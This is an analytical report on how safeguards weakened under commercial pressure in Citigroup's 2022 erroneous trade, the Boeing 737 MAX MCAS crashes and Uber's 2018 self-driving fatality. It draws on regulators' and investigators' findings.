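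### Trading halts since the flash crash

The exchanges have their own hard limit, which stops trading across the whole market when prices fall far enough in one day. The SEC first approved these halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Its order making the current version permanent (Federal Register, 2022) describes how the triggers have changed since then.

The first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of the index, so the limit grew stricter. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in 1997. The market first reached the limit that October, after a fall of only 4.5%. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first halt at a 10% fall.

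The earlier triggers for halting trading turned out to be too loose. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the market fell 9% and then rebounded without setting off a halt. The stock exchange IEX recalls in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) that the consensus afterwards favoured a halt. In 2012 the SEC approved new triggers at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index than the one used before. Either of the first two falls stops trading for 15 minutes unless it comes late in the day, and the third closes the market until the next day.

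The market reached the 7% trigger four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March it reached the trigger one second after the opening. Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. Across the four days, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them.

It is less clear that the halts calmed traders. A group of exchanges and industry advisers, including people from the trading firms Citadel Securities and Virtu, concluded in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that they appeared to have done so. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade association, also judged the halts effective in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and saw no sign of harm, but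 found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. That caution seems right, because the market closed below the level at which it had halted on three of the four days, and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without the halts.

The halts did well, though, as a safeguard that people might be tempted to ignore. No trading firm can override them, and they apply to every exchange at once, so an exchange cannot win business from its rivals by staying open. The market's data systems test the halts four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. Knight, by contrast, left Power Peg untested for seven years after moving its counter. Since 2022 the exchanges have also had to send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) still lists the triggers as 7%, 13% and 20%.

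These halts would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some stocks and selling others. An error at one firm can do great damage without moving the whole index by 7%, so each firm needs its own limits.

### Citigroup's error of May 2022

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

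The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority follows the order through Citigroup's controls. A data feed was down and the system used a price of minus one instead, so the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, but most came from soft blocks, all of which the trader dismissed with one click.

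| Control | Could the trader override it? | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on the size of each order ($2 billion or 200 million shares) | No | $248 billion |
| Warnings about order size and the basket's total value | Yes | None |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | None |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | No | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | $163 billion |

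About $25 billion of orders could still be traded. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Unlike Knight's router, the trading algorithm slowed the sale by spreading it over the whole day. Otherwise, the loss would probably have been much larger.

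Hard and soft blocks had clearly different results, although this was one trader on one morning. Soft limits can still be useful where large orders are often legitimate and a person has time to think about each warning. Here, the most important warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and did not include that value because of the missing data.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 the cap was $4 billion, about a hundredth of the erroneous order. Citigroup had never extended the block to London, and the FCA found that it would have cancelled the entire basket there. The gap was similar to Knight's, in that one part of the firm had a working safeguard and another part that did the same kind of trading had none.

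One of the automatic suspensions had also become weaker. It paused trading in a stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. This was sensible, since at 5% ordinary price movements would have kept interrupting legitimate orders. But nobody reviewed the setting for the next two years, and the FCA found that at 5% the control would have suspended more of the erroneous orders.

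Human monitoring did little to make up for these gaps. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team should have seen more alerts, but its software filtered out most of them, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, shows that even Citigroup's hard limits did not always hold. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the equities business changed a cap on the size of automated price quotes about 985 times without the approval that company policy required, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but the cap was not a hard limit in practice because traders could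 reset it themselves. In January 2021, staff switched off some duplicate checks, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. That May, the system sent more than a million child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second.

Citigroup's internal auditors warned in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks, and that erroneous orders might disrupt the market as a result. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm's controls repeatedly between 2018 and early 2022. Citigroup fixed many of the problems, but too slowly for the regulator. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it a total of £61.6 million.

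Neither regulator found that Citigroup had left out the London block to save money or protect revenue. The difficulty of building one is not a convincing explanation either, because Citigroup added a block 11 days after the error.

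## Boeing's flight-control software on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on one faulty sensor pushed their noses down. Unlike in the Knight Capital case, documents connect a commercial target to the safeguards that failed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and its staff planned how to present the software so that it would not add to training.

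The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews.

### How MCAS worked

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and because the 737 sits low on the ground, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce lift, which tips the nose up further. The control column then becomes easier to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall, although certification rules require it to become harder.

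Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high in manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the following happened:

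1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about nine seconds.
2. The pilots pulled back on the column and used a thumb switch to move the stabiliser the other way.
3. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS read the same faulty sensor and began again.

Pilots could end the cycle with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

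On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

### The value of avoiding a simulator

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's rival jet. It chose to put new engines on the existing 737 rather than build a completely new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated at the time that the new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

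Keeping the old design also appealed to airlines because pilots who already flew the 737 might need little retraining. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, grades such training from Level A, which can consist of printed material, up to Level E. Level B can be done on a computer and needs no simulator.

Under Boeing's contract with Southwest, signed in December 2011, a simulator training requirement would have cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft by January 2017, so the total would have been between $200 million and $391 million. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B training, which doesn't require a simulator, was a "design objective" of the programme.

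The contract gave Boeing a reason to avoid simulator training, and two documents from 2013 show that this aim affected safety decisions. In February, an engineer raised the idea of a synthetic airspeed system, which computes the aircraft's speed so that pilots can compare it with the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the system for the MAX because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. It might have helped the pilots work out which readings to trust, though it is unclear whether it would have saved either aircraft.

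The other document is the minutes of a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. There was a technical argument for this description, since both functions move the stabiliser automatically. But according to the minutes, another reason was that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The minutes are much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the Southwest contract, because they record why staff chose a particular description of the software that later failed.

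Other signs of commercial pressure are less conclusive. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it also reminded staff of the schedule. Most large engineering projects have deadlines, and the clock would have drawn little attention if the aircraft had been safe. Boeing's decision in 2012 to cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money is more worrying, but nothing shows that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

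Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, warned in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality there. Pierson said he told the general manager that the military would stop production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". The exchange is some evidence of the factory's priorities, but MCAS was flawed in its design and would have been just as dangerous in a perfectly built aircraft.

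Boeing could have afforded the largest possible payment to Southwest. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than 100 times that amount. But the training promise was worth more than that one payment, because Boeing was making it to other customers too. In July 2014 Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. If the FAA had then required one, Boeing would have had to withdraw a public claim about its best-selling aircraft.

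The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked for simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and persuaded at least one of them to drop the request. In December 2017 he boasted to a colleague that he was saving the company "a sick amount" of money. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud over what he had told the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

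### A stronger system with one sensor

Boeing originally designed a weaker version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when separate instruments measured both a high angle of attack and a high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign because the aircraft did not handle well enough near a stall at low speed. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. Some increase made sense, since the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. But the redesign also removed a safeguard against false activation. At low speed the software no longer needed the acceleration signal, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate it.

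Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

The pilots were the main remaining safeguard. The FAA assumed in its guidance that a pilot would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In November 2012, Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and its test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a result the pilot called "catastrophic".

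The difference matters because the later version of MCAS moved the stabiliser quickly, at about 0.27 degrees a second. The stabiliser would have moved 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after a little over nine. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would have had to reverse the whole movement before the next one began.

One Boeing test pilot's slow response was a good reason to test more pilots, especially as airline pilots would be facing other alarms and would know less about the aircraft, but it didn't establish how long most pilots would take. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it, though the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

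Boeing also made the pilots less likely to recognise the problem. On 30 March 2016, within hours of the decision to strengthen MCAS, it asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the decision and the request.

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know what was moving the stabiliser, because they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. The procedure ended with the cutout switches, and Boeing said it would work whatever the cause. A manual that describes every function can also make the important ones harder to find. But the procedure helps only if pilots recognise the problem in time, and MCAS did not behave like the failure they had practised. It stopped when they used the thumb switch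 and started again a few seconds later, while a false sensor reading set off several other warnings.

Boeing had another chance to notice the problem during a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Boeing's test pilots discounted the concern, much as the shuttle engineers in Vaughan's account came to accept damaged seals.

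The aircraft also had an alert meant to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015, discovered it in August 2017, and planned to fix it in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

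Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker that it developed for the US Air Force from the 767 airliner. That version compares readings from two sensors, and pilots can override it by moving the control column. Boeing could not simply have copied the software to the 737 MAX, because the two aircraft handle differently. But the tanker's design makes it hard to argue that using a second sensor was impractical or that nobody at the company had thought of it. As at Citigroup, one part of the business had a protection that another part left out.

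### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers do some of the checks on a new aircraft, an arrangement known as delegated oversight. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, selected employees of a manufacturer check designs against FAA rules and approve them on the agency's behalf. At Boeing these employees were called authorized representatives.

There is a good case for letting Boeing employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than outsiders do, and the FAA would otherwise need enough engineers of its own to repeat their work. But their employer profited from approval, so they could not provide independent validation. The same problem arises when AI developers choose who evaluates their models.

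On the MAX, the representatives' knowledge was not the problem. They had most of the information that the FAA needed:

| Date | What representatives knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to play down MCAS as a new function | One representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | One asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 2015–2018 | At least four knew that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds | None told the FAA |
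| 2016 | One raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
| 2017 | The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most aircraft | One representative agreed to delay the fix until 2020 and did not tell the FAA |

The representatives asked the right questions in 2015 and 2016, and an FAA engineer with no access to Boeing's internal discussions might never have thought of them. But the representatives raised these questions only with colleagues who were trying to finish the aircraft.

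Boeing's 2016 survey suggests why. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents may not be typical, but these figures are high for employees whose value to the FAA depends on being able to speak freely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that some of the silences did not break FAA rules or guidance. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore not have been enough.

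Several FAA officials described cases in which managers overruled the agency's technical specialists after Boeing objected. In one, the specialists had wanted better lightning protection on the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

These cases support the committee's view that the FAA was too deferential, but they do not explain how MCAS was approved. Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor change, and the FAA's offices shared information poorly and did not ask Boeing enough questions. Nobody overruled a specialist who had asked for a second sensor. Even managers who always backed their specialists might have approved MCAS, because the specialists did not know how powerful it had become.

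New airliner designs since 1982 have commonly had a central system that shows pilots which faults have occurred and helps them decide what to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The FAA made this commercial trade-off openly, in a recorded decision about a known risk, which makes it easier to defend than the treatment of MCAS. But it left pilots with less help in sorting through several warnings at once, as the crews in both crashes had to do.

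### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had enough information to reconsider the whole design. In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to an unwanted nose-down movement, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet, so far fewer crashes were expected during a few months of repairs. The FAA also expected the new advice to help pilots. But the decision relied on the same assumption about how pilots would respond that had just proved wrong,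 and by then the agency knew that Boeing had not tested how the combined warnings would affect a crew.

Boeing continued to argue for minimal training, and in January 2019 it recommended that MCAS training be Level A, which could consist of reading. On 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough, and nine days later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union, Canada and others had acted. It had the power to stop the flights throughout those months, but said it lacked the data to justify doing so. Its own estimate of 15 crashes suggests that it required too much certainty before acting.

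### Pilots, maintenance and the airlines

Some observers put more of the blame on the airlines and their crews. In 2019 the aviation writer William Langewiesche argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that poor flying skills were central to both crashes. Lion Air was especially open to this criticism because the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016 and it had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots and working them hard.

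The strongest evidence for this view comes from the aircraft's previous flight. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a faulty refurbished sensor, and MCAS activated on the next flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabiliser and the switches, so the next crew did not know what had happened or what had worked.

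That flight shows that pilots could overcome the failure, but only with difficulty, since the two at the controls needed help from a third. Pilot intervention is a weak safeguard if it depends on a spare pilot being in the cockpit.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report, published in October 2019. The first five concerned Boeing's design and its certification, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS and the alert that did not work. The other four were the miscalibrated sensor, the failure to detect the miscalibration during installation, the incomplete log entry, and the crew's difficulty in managing the repeated activations and alarms. The investigators also rejected photographs that the mechanic offered as proof of the installation test, because they showed a different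 aircraft.

This seems a fairer account than one that blames only Boeing or only the airline, but Boeing's part mattered more. On an older 737, the same bad sensor would have produced false warnings but would not have set off MCAS. Maintenance errors and mistakes by tired or poorly trained crews are bound to happen across a worldwide fleet, and a backup exists to keep them from being fatal.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure responds to criticism of the pilots partly by citing their flying hours. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on the 737 and the first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, but the first officer had only 207. Flying hours are a weak reply, because a pilot can fly thousands of routine hours without practising a rare emergency. Indonesian investigators found that weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's performance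 had already appeared in training.

The Ethiopian crash is stronger evidence against the critics' claim that the standard procedure made MCAS safe, even though better control of the speed might have saved the crew. The pilots had Boeing's advice from November and followed the procedure's main step by using the cutout switches. But the engines were still at take-off power, and at high speed the pilots could not turn the stabiliser wheel by hand.

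*Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on the Ethiopian flight, heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time. This legal admission settles who must pay, but it cannot settle how much the pilots' actions contributed, and it does not cover the Lion Air crash.

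### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government puts a charge on hold while the company meets certain conditions. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes how that agreement failed and how the case continued.

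Two days before the agreement to defer Boeing's prosecution was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later the department nevertheless agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial measures. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. A lawyer for the victims' families wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that O'Connor had agreed with many of their objections but found no legal basis for refusing to dismiss it.

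On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to revive the case. It held that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, since Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. In 2023, while the agreement was still in force, the same court had rejected an earlier challenge as premature, as the lawyer pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy. In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, according to *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026).

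The case produced a public admission and a large payment, but its deterrent effect is doubtful. Boeing broke the first agreement and received a second, and no jury has considered the evidence against the company. Under the ruling, prosecutors can still bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions deal directly with what went wrong on the MAX:

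- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.
- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and must give those employees an adviser within the agency.
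- Managers at a manufacturer face penalties if they interfere with these employees' work.

The first provision would have applied to MCAS, and the second would have given the FAA a reason to ask for the ten-second result. But the law kept delegated oversight, and the representatives still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel that the law set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing had improved the arrangement but that retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions about pay.

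The law also barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for managing warnings, a requirement the agency had waived for the original MAX. Two later versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were running late, and Boeing said it might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Congress exempted both in December 2022. In return, it required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including an additional check on angle-of-attack readings.

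One reasonable argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 could make mistakes if the cockpits gave warnings differently. The added check also addressed the fault that had caused the crashes more directly than a new warning system would have. But the argument for consistency would also favour keeping the old cockpit in every future 737, and the safety deadline threatened Boeing's product because of Boeing's own delays.

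### Inspection authority since 2019

After the second crash, the FAA also took over the final inspection of each new MAX, which Boeing employees had done on its behalf. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it began to hand this work back, with Boeing and the FAA inspecting aircraft in alternate weeks.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA said that Boeing could issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA decided this because both sides had found comparable production quality over the previous eight months. Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks was a sensible test, since their inspectors were looking at aircraft from the same factories in the same period. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results, and had a strong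 reason to be careful until it got its authority back. The FAA's promised continuing audits will be a better test, provided that it still compares its findings with Boeing's.

These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. They would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the approved design. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory, and its inspection did not prevent that accident. A final inspection can easily miss a fault that later work has covered up. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that government inspectors will remain in the factories and look for defects earlier in production, which may well be a better use of their time.

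After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and to 47 by the summer of 2026, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, expected Boeing to ask for a further increase.

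## Emergency braking in Uber's self-driving test cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to step in when its software suppressed braking, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to correct its software's errors. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped assigning a second person to work in the car.

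The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot set rules.

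### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from what objects of that class usually do and where this one had been.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Someone who has just crossed one lane will probably cross the next, but the software could not predict that without those positions. It also treated anything classed as "other" as stationary, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

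| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
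| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software plotted a route around Herzberg, and 0.3 seconds later it calculated that this would no longer work.

Uber designed the software to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression. It applied when avoiding a collision would take a very abrupt increase in braking, or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

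If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

In Tempe, the alert sounded only when the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterward.

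Removing the one-second delay, which has drawn much of the attention, would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum Uber allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would still have left the car hitting her at 30 to 35 mph. An alert at that point would have come only moments before Vasquez looked up anyway. The more serious failure was that the software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising that she was crossing the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

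### The missing layers

Test software is bound to make mistakes, so safe testing depends on other protections against crashes. Uber had removed or weakened three of these protections and had never set up a fourth.

| Layer | Reason for its absence | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic braking | Possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Uber's own, more limited braking, and the operator |
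| Immediate emergency braking by Uber's software | False alarms could cause dangerous braking | A one-second delay, and the operator |
| A second operator | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars | The remaining operator, with a camera that supervisors rarely checked |
| A safety plan and dedicated safety staff | No engineering reason given | The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management |

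The Volvo came with a system that warned the driver of a likely collision and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. This system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The conflict was a real engineering problem, but Uber's replacement was in some respects worse than Volvo's system.

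Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. The conflict was therefore a better reason to postpone testing on public roads until engineers had solved it than to test without the Volvo system.

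Uber also had a legitimate reason for action suppression. As with the fraud threshold, a system that reacts to more real dangers will usually react to more false ones, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable. Uber's refusal to brake when braking could only reduce the force of a crash is harder to defend, because by then the software had been checking the hazard for a full second and a false alarm was less likely.

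The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber removed the second operator and gave the recording to the driver. It told investigators that a tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it increase the number of test cars. The tablet does not explain how one person could do both jobs as safely as two. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was in the car to spot a hazard or notice that the driver was distracted.

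People are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and they tend to get worse as the system gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

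Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy was to dismiss them, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's video. Uber thus relied on operators' attention while knowing that some were using their phones. Human review has the same weakness when reviewers are too hurried to read the file.

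Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. According to Business Insider's 2018 investigation, engineers decided in November 2017 to suppress the car's emergency manoeuvres and rely on the operator instead, only weeks after Uber had halved the number of operators in each car. A dedicated safety manager might have noticed the combined effect of these changes. The pattern closely resembles Rasmussen's account of how overlapping defences weaken.

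### Evidence of commercial pressure

The NTSB concluded from company records, interviews and data from the car that Uber's self-driving unit had an inadequate safety culture. That conclusion is well supported, but it does not establish a motive, since a company can neglect safety through inexperience as well as haste. The best official evidence of commercial pressure is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car instead of two allowed it to run more cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* adds that the change doubled the distance a pair of drivers could cover.

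The evidence about braking is weaker. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal emails and other documents. Employees said the unit's leaders feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might close the unit, and wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride planned for about April 2018. In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Two days later several engineers announced they were turning off emergency braking and swerving. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later.

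The timing is suspicious, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if neither the operator nor other drivers were paying attention. An employee separately pointed out to Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Nobody has published a document in which the engineers say they disabled braking for the demonstration. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting about MCAS are much better evidence of motive.

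In its full investigation, Business Insider reported, with suitable caution, that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by a wish to please Khosrowshahi. A shorter version by Matousek and Bort, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, omitted the word "may".

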